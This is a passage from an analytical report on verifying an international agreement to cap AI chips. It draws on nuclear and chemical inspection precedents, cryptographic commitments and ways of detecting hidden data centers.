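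Recording the user requires extra rules. The parties could define the user as the company that contracts for the chips, trace that company to its ultimate parent as the American rule does, and ignore customers below a threshold. They could divide shared chips by time. If a Chinese developer has 10,000 chips for 60 percent of the hours in a quarter and an Indonesian bank has them for the rest, the ledger would show 6,000 for China and 4,000 for Indonesia. Averaging wouldn't hide a short, intense training run, because 30,000 chips used for 30 days would still appear as 10,000 for the quarter. Idle time and small customers would need separate lines, or the column would no longer add up to the world total. Cloud companies will also resist naming their customers, so the declaration would need to keep the names confidential.

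The cross-check is useful only when a chip's host, owner and user belong to different states. In batches A and D, which make up 88 percent of the hypothetical stock, all three belong to the same state. A government that wanted to hide domestic chips could make all three reports agree, and smuggled chips might not appear in any report. Friendly states could also coordinate their reports. In these cases, inspectors would have to rely on production records, site visits and searches.

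### Hosts outside the agreement

If Malaysia never joins the agreement, it has no duty to report the chips or admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues deal with this by allowing only parties to the agreement to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. That would stop new shipments to other countries but would not by itself remove the chips already there.

A fallback order could keep those chips in the accounts. The host state would report a chip if that state was a party to the agreement. Otherwise the owner's state would report it, or the user's state if the owner's was not a party either. With Malaysia outside the agreement, Singapore would add the 10,000 chips to its own capped total. Singapore would then have a reason to make the company bring the chips home, or to press Malaysia to admit inspectors. Without such a rule, any company could escape the caps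 by moving its servers to a country that had not signed. If none of the three states is a party, the chips fall outside the accounts, and the parties have only intelligence and export controls to deal with them.

A host country can also accept inspectors without joining the agreement. According to an IAEA document, nuclear safeguards focused on particular facilities rather than a state's whole nuclear industry before the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. Malaysia could similarly sign a separate agreement allowing inspections at one data center.

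Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, needs a separate arrangement because China claims it. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. They suggest a similar agreement for chips, which would give inspectors an account of the finished chips awaiting shipment in Taiwan without requiring anyone to settle Taiwan's legal status first.

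### Military sites and chips in transit

A host government may not control access to a foreign military base on its territory. If the United States kept AI chips at a base in Japan, Japan might be unable to count them or let anyone else in. It would make more sense for the state that runs the base to report the chips, as the IAEA's "control" test implies.

In climate accounting, countries report fuel burned in multilateral military operations in a separate memo line, with details only if confidentiality rules permit, according to course material from the GHG Institute. *A framework for military greenhouse gas emissions reporting*, from CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, finds that voluntary military reporting is poor and that militaries lack data on their own emissions. A memo line for chips would be worse than one for fuel, because a state could put a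 forbidden project on a military base to keep its chips out of the total.

One partial solution comes from nuclear safeguards, which let a state withdraw nuclear material for a military use that its agreements don't prohibit, such as submarine fuel. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition, but the agency learns nothing classified about the activity, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. A chip agreement could likewise let a state report one total for its military chips abroad without naming the bases, as long as the total counted toward its cap. The other parties still couldn't check that total by inspection, so they would probably want to limit how many chips a state could report this way.

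Chips in transit raise the opposite problem, since several countries may handle them and none may want to report them. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the sending and receiving states agree on when responsibility for nuclear material passes between them, which can be no later than its arrival. A country does not become responsible merely because the material crosses its territory or travels in its aircraft. Under the same rules, Thailand would not have to report the 10,000 chips if they changed planes in Bangkok. The chips would stay in the sender's account until Malaysia accepted responsibility for them.

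Both the nuclear model and the MIRI draft require about two weeks' notice of a shipment. The IAEA can use the time to check and seal the material but may not delay the transfer. The MIRI draft forbids any chip transfer until the agreement's technical body approves it. Requiring approval gives inspectors more power but could hold up thousands of ordinary deliveries.

Climate inventories leave fuel for international ships and flights out of national totals and report it separately. Treating chips in transit the same way would leave a large number of them outside every national account. If the UAE imports 500,000 chips a year and each spends two weeks on the way, about 19,000 are in transit at any moment, more than enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP if they were diverted. The ledger must therefore assign every chip to a named country on each day of its journey and set a deadline after which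 a late shipment counts as missing.

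## Writing the declaration while protecting secrets

Once the parties have agreed which state is responsible for each chip, every state has to submit a list of its chips. Inspectors need enough detail to check the list, but the same detail could show a company's rivals how fast it is growing or show a hostile military which buildings to strike. Negotiators therefore have to decide what the list should contain, who sees each item, and when.

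### Contents and timetable

For each cluster above the size limit, the MIRI draft's register lists the location, the types and numbers of chips, any available serial numbers or other identifiers, and the interconnects (links between chips). Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

Scher and colleagues also consider staggered deadlines instead of a single 120-day deadline. Data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 another 30. This would suit intelligence services, which need time to find the smaller sites, but it would also give states longer to hide them.

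The closest precedent between rivals is START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces. The US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* lists the treaty's deadlines, and the department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* contains its mapping rules.

| | MIRI draft | START I |
|---|---|---|
| First full data | Within 120 days after entry into force | Before signature, and again within 30 days after entry into force |
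| Full update | At least every 90 days | Every six months |
| Changes in between | Transfer notices and destruction certificates | Within 5 days of each change |
| Movements | 14 days before, with approval | Within 48 hours after arrival, for missiles not deployed |
| Identifiers | Serial numbers where available | For missiles built for mobile launchers |
| Places | Location of each cluster | Coordinates to the nearest minute (about a mile), with site diagrams |

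American and Soviet negotiators saw each other's figures before they signed the treaty. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, an American commentary on the treaty's data, explains that the figures described both arsenals as of September 1, 1990, which left time to study them before the signing in July 1991. Under the MIRI draft, the parties would exchange registers only after the agreement took effect, so they would have to negotiate any cap from estimates.

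Listing a figure in the START data did not mean that the other side accepted it, so either side could challenge it later. A country with none of an item wrote "NONE", while a dash meant that the category did not apply and a blank meant that data would follow. If a chip register used the same rule, a state that left out chips would be making a false statement. The Soviet Union listed 37 fixed test launchers, although the treaty allowed 25, and had to destroy 12 before the limit took effect. A chip agreement could likewise give states time to get under a cap, so that none would have to lie in its first declaration to appear compliant.

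### What each entry gives away

| Entry | What it could reveal | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where to strike, sabotage or spy | Hostile militaries |
| Type and number of chips | How much training the owner could do, and how fast it is expanding | Competitors, investors |
| Serial numbers | Who sold the chips, and whether anyone smuggled them | Export-control officials |
| Interconnects | Whether the site suits large training runs | Competitors, intelligence services |
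| Transfer notices | Where new capacity will open | Competitors, thieves |
| Owner and user | A cloud company's customers | Competitors, intelligence services |

The last entry matters only if the parties adopt a ledger of hosts, owners and users.

Locations are sensitive because an attacker could use a list of data centers to choose targets. Baker argues that states have managed similar or worse concerns before. Nearly all have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Many large data centers are also public knowledge. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so declaring the location of a larger one reveals little. The number of chips in a data center and the names of its customers are harder to learn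 from outside.

Serial numbers may be the hardest item for China to hand over. An American official who had them could ask the manufacturer where it shipped each chip and then trace the dealers who smuggled some of them into China. Chinese owners would have good reason to leave smuggled chips out of the register unless the United States promised not to use it to enforce its export controls.

Military computing raises a problem that the START negotiators also faced at naval shipyards, where they could not adequately protect sensitive equipment during inspections. They listed submarines under repair as being at their home bases, which kept the shipyards outside the treaty. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, they judged this acceptable partly because satellites and other national intelligence can generally monitor submarines. Satellites can't count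 chips inside a building, so a similar exemption for military data centers would leave a much larger gap.

### Limiting who sees the detail

The simplest protection is to publish only a national total and leave the detail with the inspectorate. In a small country, even a total can reveal a company's holdings. If two companies own all 50,000 chips there, the one with 30,000 can work out that its rival has 20,000. The inspectorate could avoid this by publishing one figure for several small countries together.

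The IAEA does not share most of what it learns about a state with other governments. Its model safeguards agreement, which Scher and colleagues quote, requires it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agreement forbids the agency to pass information to other states, although it may give specific information to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Scher and colleagues add that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises without taking a copy. A chip agreement could treat lists of serial numbers the same way.

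Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, routinely receive one another's declarations because each wants to judge for itself whether the others are complying. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, classifies confidential material as restricted, protected or highly protected. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a special commission can hear disputes over breaches.

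START I let each side see the other's data but kept part of it from the public. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* says the United States normally did not classify the coordinates of its facilities, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep the coordinates of its sensitive sites from the public. The two sides therefore agreed not to publish the coordinates or site diagrams they received from each other.

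These precedents suggest tiers of access to chip declarations. The public could see national totals, other parties could see totals by chip model, and the inspectorate could hold the full register. Only inspectors visiting a site would need to see its serial numbers and network layout.

The MIRI draft departs from this pattern by requiring its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, even though the body must also protect commercial and state secrets. France or the United Arab Emirates would therefore show its full register to both powers, and each power would see the other's. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on doing their own analysis, which seems right. But under this arrangement, the two powers cannot rely on the technical body's discretion to keep their secrets from each other.

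### Managed access during visits

Inspectors can also learn secrets by walking through a building. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through "managed access", which lets the host limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings or rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

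In a data center, the host could cover customer names on the racks and turn off screens that show running jobs. Inspectors could read the serial numbers printed on the hardware without connecting their own devices. At sensitive sites, the MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. In challenge inspections, it requires inspectors to report only information relevant to the agreement.

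A cover can hide forbidden chips as well as secrets. Suppose a military host covers a row of racks and says they hold unrelated equipment. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts at full power, so if the row's supply could deliver only 5 kilowatts, the racks could not be running sixteen H100s at full speed. The chips could still be there, switched off, and inspectors would need to look under the cover or scan it to rule that out. If the rules let the host decide what to cover, inspectors should therefore be able to choose which test replaces a visual check.

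### Committing to a list without showing it

A state can use a cryptographic "commitment" to hand over a list now and reveal its contents later. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that the other side cannot read the list and the state can no longer change it.

The basic tool is a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's length. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 3 × 10^38.

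The state adds a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it, which makes guessing the entry infeasible. Without that number, a rival who knows that a site holds between 0 and 100,000 H100s could hash every possible entry in under a second and see which result matches the declared hash.

If the state hashed the whole list at once, it would have to reveal the whole list to prove any one entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries separately and then combining the hashes in pairs. For example, a state might have eight data centers holding 40,000, 20,000, 60,000, 10,000, 30,000, 15,000, 5,000 and 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 200,000 in all. It hashes each entry with its random number to get h1 to h8. It then hashes h1 with h2 to get h12, h3 with h4 to get h34, and so on. The next round gives h1234 and h5678, and the last combines those two into a single hash, the root,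 which is all the state hands over.

Later the inspectors ask to see entry 3. The state shows them the entry, its random number and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The inspectors can now do the remaining steps themselves.

| Inspectors hash | Result |
|---|---|
| Entry 3 with its random number | h3 |
| h3 with h4 | h34 |
| h12 with h34 | h1234 |
| h1234 with h5678 | The root |

If the result matches the root they already hold, the entry read 60,000 all along. If the state had changed it to 50,000 after learning of the visit, h3 and every hash above it would be different. The inspectors learn nothing about what the other seven entries contain. They can tell roughly how many entries the list has, but the state can disguise this by adding blank ones. To open one entry in a list of a million, the state would have to supply only 20 extra hashes.

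The inspectors must choose after they receive the root, and a public random number can show that nobody rigged the choice. The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2025) suggests this method for a state that wants to show, through satellite observation, that some of its missile silos are empty.

### The escrow proposal

*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed such commitments because most states are reluctant to declare their warheads. A fuller version, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018), uses North Korea as its example. The United States had asked North Korea for a complete declaration of its nuclear sites and weapons, but this would give Washington a target list if talks collapsed. Under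 the proposal, North Korean diplomats would first hand over only a root, perhaps before negotiations began, then open entries one by one as the talks advanced.

Their tree has a place for every point on a grid covering the country. At a spacing of one minute of latitude and longitude, North Korea needs 151,200 points, although the paper estimates there are only 100 to 200 sites. Each point holds a commitment to either a site or the absence of one. If American intelligence suspects a building, the United States can name its coordinates, and North Korea must reveal what it committed to at that point. An undeclared site triggers a special inspection at once, but a declared one can be inspected later.

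Each entry also has an outer and an inner layer. The outer layer gives the site's type, coordinates and status, and a hash of the inner layer, which lists the weapons and nuclear material. The state can open the outer layer first and the inner one just before a visit. The outer layer also includes a random number from the inspectors, which shows that the state made the commitment after receiving the number.

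Much of this would work for chips. The outer layer could hold the location and operator, and inner layers could hold the chip count, serial numbers and customers. A map of China at the same spacing would need about 8 million points, which an ordinary computer could hash quickly. States could exchange roots before negotiating a cap, as the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged figures before signing START I. They could later show that they had not adjusted their numbers to suit the outcome. The parties would need to limit how many points each could ask to see, since a state that could query the whole map would obtain the full list of sites.

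Revealing sites slowly suits chips less well than nuclear weapons. Philippe and colleagues assume a freeze in which North Korea does not move weapons between sites, whereas data centers constantly receive new chips, so states would have to issue a new root with each 90-day update. A state that opened one site a week would need nearly four years to reveal 200. By then many of the chips would be obsolete, and some could have been used for forbidden training for years. For an agreement that limits training, an escrow is therefore more useful during the months of negotiation than as a substitute for an open register afterwards.

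### Proving that a total is under the cap

A state may be willing to show that it is under a cap but not by how much. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets someone verify a statement without learning anything else.

One method uses commitments that inspectors can add together without opening them. In a toy version, a state commits to a count of v thousand chips by choosing a secret random number r, calculating 2^v × 3^r, and reporting only the remainder after division by 23. If one site has 3 thousand chips and r is 2, then 2^3 × 3^2 is 72, and the state reports 3. If another site has 4 thousand chips and r is 3, then 2^4 × 3^3 is 432, and the state reports 18.

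The inspectors see only the 3 and the 18. They multiply these to get 54, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The state then reveals that the chips add up to 7 thousand and the random numbers to 5. The inspectors calculate 2^7 × 3^5, which is 31,104 and also leaves a remainder of 8. They have checked the total without learning how many chips each site has. With numbers this small anyone could cheat, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

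To hide the total as well, the state proves that the gap between the total and the cap is not negative. If the cap is 10 thousand chips and the total is 7 thousand, the gap in thousands is 3, or 0011 in binary. The state commits to each binary digit separately and proves that each is a 0 or a 1, and the inspectors check that the digits combine to give the gap. Four binary digits can only represent a number from 0 to 15, so the total cannot exceed the cap. Every site's entry needs the same kind of proof, because otherwise the state could invent a site with minus 50,000 chips to lower the total.

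More general proofs can cover almost any rule that programmers can write as arithmetic. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a prototype for tracking warheads. Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for repair, its owner sends the other side a commitment to the new record and a proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite a warhead's history. If a blizzard makes a train exceed the 80 hours that the rules allow for a journey, the owner cannot produce the usual proof and must flag and explain an exception. Inspectors could handle late chip shipments the same way.

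These proofs check changes to one warhead at a time, and the records hide even the number of warheads. A proof about a national total would have to cover every entry. The prototype took about 33 minutes on a rented server to produce each proof, and the other side could check it in less than 25 milliseconds. If a proof for each of 10,000 chip clusters took as long, a hundred such servers could produce them all in a little over two days, which is fast enough for a register that changes every 90 days.

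Much of the computation comes from hashing everything with both an American and a Russian function, since neither country trusts the other's. An American-Chinese system could pair SHA-256 with SM3, the Chinese standard. A forger would then have to break both, but a flaw in either one might still leak information. Protecting secrecy as well would require the more elaborate combinations that Philippe and colleagues mention. The prototype's proofs also rely on shared parameters from a setup phase. A party that generated these alone could keep the secret numbers used to create them and forge proofs, so both sides would have to take part in the setup.

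### False entries

Cryptography can prevent a state from changing its declaration later, but it cannot show that the declaration was true. Suppose the cap is 220,000 H100-equivalents, and the third data center in the eight-site example holds 90,000 instead of the declared 60,000. The root would still match the declaration, and the state could correctly prove that its declared total of 200,000 was under the cap, even though its real total was 230,000.

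Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that any such system relies on accurate data, but they expect to get it because the United States and Russia already keep warhead inventories for their own use. Keeping a second, false set of books would increase the risk of losing track of a weapon, and the other side's satellites or intercepts might expose the inconsistency. This argument is weaker for chips. Governments would have to assemble their inventories from company records, and losing track of a thousand chips would be far less dangerous than losing a warhead.

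A commitment makes lying riskier, because a state must choose its false entries before it knows which ones the inspectors will open. If they open entry 3 and their count of 90,000 H100-equivalents doesn't match it, the state cannot claim that it sent them an old version of the list. A map-based tree also lets inspectors prove that the state left out a data center, but only once they have found it.

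## Checking that the first declaration is complete

Every later account starts from the baseline declaration, so a chip left out of it never appears as missing. Suppose a state owns 1,000,000 AI chips and declares 980,000. Over the next year it adds 100,000 chips, scraps 50,000 and reports both figures honestly. The expected closing stock is 1,030,000, and inspectors count 1,030,000, so the books balance. They will balance the year after too. If the 20,000 undeclared chips perform like H100s, they could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 73 days.

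Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement starts. That makes the search smaller, but it still has no clear end point. Inspectors know when they have finished counting the chips in a declared data center, but if they search a country for hidden chips and find none, they can't tell whether there are none or whether they looked in the wrong places.

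### Chips a state might leave out

A government can unintentionally file an incomplete declaration. It may not know who holds the smuggled chips in its territory, and the owners have good reason not to report them. Scher and colleagues estimate that China has 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s. Universities and small companies may not realize that the rules apply to them. Servers usually hold eight H100s each, so a laboratory with three servers would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16.

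Failed chips are easy to overlook because their owners have often written them off. Suppose 5 percent of a state's million chips have failed and are in storage. If a repair shop could fix a third of them, the state could have nearly 17,000 working chips that nobody had thought to list. This is why the MIRI draft keeps broken chips on the register.

Other omissions would be deliberate. A government may not want anyone else to know where its classified computing programs are. Scher and colleagues argue that even these programs will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Their argument is more convincing for Nvidia chips, since most buyers' governments do not control Nvidia, than for chips that a Chinese factory makes for the Chinese state. A government could also put new chips straight into storage. Sixteen thousand H100s would fill 2,000 servers, which would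 fit in an ordinary warehouse.

### Four declarations that inspectors tried to check

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a secret program to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same center, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. According to Baker, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. After invading Kuwait, it also planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but dropped the plan when bombing accidentally destroyed equipment it needed. The full program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. The IAEA had carried out 26 inspection missions in Iraq since May 1991, according to United Nations (1994).

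North Korea submitted its initial report in May 1992. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), it then showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said was all it had ever separated from used reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste. If North Korea was telling the truth, the samples should have matched each other and the history of the fuel, but they did not. The IAEA concluded that there had been several operations and therefore more plutonium, though it couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

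American satellite images then showed two structures of the kind that usually hold nuclear waste. North Korea had left them off its list and disguised them with trees and other camouflage. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that officials briefly visited one suspected site in September 1992, saw a one-story building under military control, and later received information that it had a level below ground. North Korea refused a second visit because the site was military and the IAEA had used information from another country. In February 1993 the agency formally requested access to both sites, and a month later North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

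In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that, according to Fischer, made it virtually impossible to reconstruct the fuel's history. The United States then negotiated a freeze on North Korea's program that delayed a full check of the 1992 declaration by at least five years. In Fischer's account, the United States decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, as long as North Korea separated no more.

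South Africa is the main success. It signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete (Belfer Center, *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*). The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors tried to work out how much enriched uranium the country's plants could have produced since the 1970s and compared this with the declared amount. South Africa gave them access to every site they asked to see, along with records of production, imports, equipment downtime and electricity use. The agreement required it to keep records for only five years, but many older ones had survived.

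Even so, the uranium-235 balances at both enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies. Staff had measured the enriched uranium carefully but not the depleted uranium left over, because managers thought it was worth little. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team made four more visits and examined thousands of records before concluding that the pilot plant's output was consistent with the declaration. By then the agency had carried out 22 inspection missions in the country, and it had not yet explained the discrepancy at the second plant.

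In March 1993, while two members of the team were in South Africa, its president announced that the country had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart before signing the agreement. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled that South Africa had melted the uranium from the bombs into ingots and presented them as part of its initial inventory. The declaration of material was therefore complete, although South Africa had concealed what the material had been for. In 1992 the inspectors had visited the desert site where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests, and officials had told them that a building there was an air force store and workshop.

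Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then found discrepancies between the declaration and their own samples and documents. Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times over the following years without resolving the main questions. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin in April 2017, when it should have had none left. Many of the questions were still open when the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

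### Why cooperation mattered more than detection

The inspectors in North Korea did better detective work than those in South Africa. Starting with a tiny sample, they found a false statement within months, whereas the team in South Africa visited a nuclear test site without learning what it was. But North Korea could refuse to let inspectors follow up, while South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it. South Africa's old records were useful only because it chose to hand them over, and Syria's amendments show that a government can keep talking to inspectors for years without telling them everything.

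The four cases also suggest that inspectors need evidence that does not come from the state's ledgers. In North Korea, that evidence came from the chemistry of the samples. Examining a chip does not reveal what other chips its owner has, but examining a developer's models might. Suppose a company declares 5,000 H100s and has a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would have needed almost ten months. If training took three months according to the company's logs, it must have used about 16,000 chips. The company may have rented the others, in which case inspectors can ask who it rented them from.

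Inspectors could check the first declaration against electricity records, as they did in South Africa. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If a site declares 50,000 H100s but has drawn 130 megawatts for a year, its owner would have to explain what used the other half of the power. Inspectors would also have to expect gaps in honest records, as with the South African uranium. A company that kept no list of its failed chips because they were worthless would look much like one that had hidden them.

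### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA already had the right to make "special inspections" at undeclared places, the kind it demanded in North Korea. In practice, Baker explains, governments think these inspections are appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation. Requesting one is therefore close to making an accusation, and the agency rarely makes such requests. It did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed a building there that news reports said might have held a reactor.

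The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 made access to undeclared places more routine. States that adopt it must report their nuclear material and also related places and activities, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories, closed plants, other buildings at nuclear sites, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location in the country, and can look around and take radiation measurements there if the samples don't settle the matter. As in challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that can't provide access must try to satisfy the inspectors another way.

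The wider reporting duty helps even if a state ignores it. If inspectors discover a centrifuge factory that a state should have reported, they have good reason to suspect an enrichment plant too. A chip agreement could similarly require states to declare chip repair shops, server assembly plants and every building with a power supply above a few megawatts. Leaving one out would be a violation even if inspectors had not yet found any chips.

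Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the protocol. This may mean that the protocol deters cheating, or only that few states have tested it. Inspectors did discover undeclared nuclear activities in Iran while it was applying the protocol, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning the details.

### Where inspectors can look

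Sales records are the natural place to start. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers, from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, and from distributors. A country's own authorities would see the full records, while international inspectors might check only samples. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public information, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips. Sales records identify the buyers, but inspectors would still have to find out where the buyers put the chips.

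Data centers also need a lot of specialized equipment besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden sites. If a manufacturer has delivered 10 megawatts of cooling equipment to a building that its owner says is a warehouse, inspectors should visit. Inspectors could also compare a data center's design with the finished building to rule out hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

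Inspectors can interview the people who build and run data centers, including electricians and air conditioning technicians. Scher and colleagues expect interviews to work better for a country's own authorities than for foreign inspectors. This seems right, since a technician in a police state is unlikely to tell a foreigner about a secret government project. They rate whistleblower programs as most useful to the international side. Whistleblowers are especially likely to expose large projects, because more people know about them. If 200 people know about a hidden site and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18 percent. A government could make both figures much lower by threatening the families of potential whistleblowers.

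Intelligence agencies have so far been the main source of leads on undeclared nuclear sites. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be such sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special postwar powers. A chip inspectorate would probably depend on tips too, and most would come from the United States and China, each with an interest in accusing the other. The inspectorate would need some information of its own to judge these tips. Krawec describes an IAEA database that collects news reports, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI now, without any government's permission.

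All these methods produce suspicions that inspectors must confirm by visiting the site. Scher and colleagues note that a large data center is unmistakable from the inside, but a small one may be gone by the time inspectors arrive. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers, which a few trucks could remove within the 24 hours' notice that the Additional Protocol allows. Nuclear inspectors can often find traces of material that a state has moved, but chips leave no residue. Heavy power lines and cooling equipment do remain, and the building's supposed purpose may not explain them. Inspectors could also ask for satellite coverage of the exits from the moment they give notice.

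### How small a hidden site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, although the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

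At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use the same air-cooled machines that hospitals and hotels use. A site with 100 fits into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The number of places to check also rises steeply as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the smaller size, a hidden site could also pass for one of millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers.

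Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one open study. For that study, Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and four small sites are too few to show where detection begins to fail. More effort, or the better satellites that intelligence agencies have, might reveal smaller sites.

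The figure is really a limit on power, so the number of H100-equivalents that can escape notice will grow as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

Deliberate concealment makes completeness harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also use ownership data to derive a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips. They expect further work to account for most of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, leaving about a million. This ceiling is not very reassuring, since a million H100s could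 finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a day and a half.

A state that built underground could also generate its own electricity, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough for 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the seabed as another hiding place. Satellites probably would not detect the heat of a working site except in shallow, calm water. But large training runs need constant repairs, which would be difficult inside a sealed capsule under the sea. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The shipyards and cable-laying vessels needed for construction would also be visible. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

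Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about smaller sites. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty only below 100. Their appendix to the MIRI draft sets out when clusters of each size should be under monitoring. The table compares this schedule with how long a cluster would take to reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization.

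| H100-equivalents | Signs visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Large power lines and cooling plant | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machines | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | Year 2 |

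For all but the largest sites, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first break the ban. The schedule works less well for the draft's stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models, which 1,000 H100s could exceed in little more than a day.

The two views differ mainly in who they assume is searching. Scher and colleagues assume that each government uses its own police, tax records and reporting laws to find chips in its territory, with foreign inspectors observing. A government that wants to find a university's 100 chips probably can. Koopmanschap and Barten ask what outsiders could detect, which is the relevant question if the government itself is hiding the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that consolidating known chips may not give enough assurance against a state that undermines its own search, and would rely on intelligence and challenge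 inspections in that case. A secret site far too small for satellites to recognize could violate their low training limit, so Koopmanschap and Barten's more pessimistic view is the safer one for an agreement between rivals.

### Amnesties, payment and staged entry

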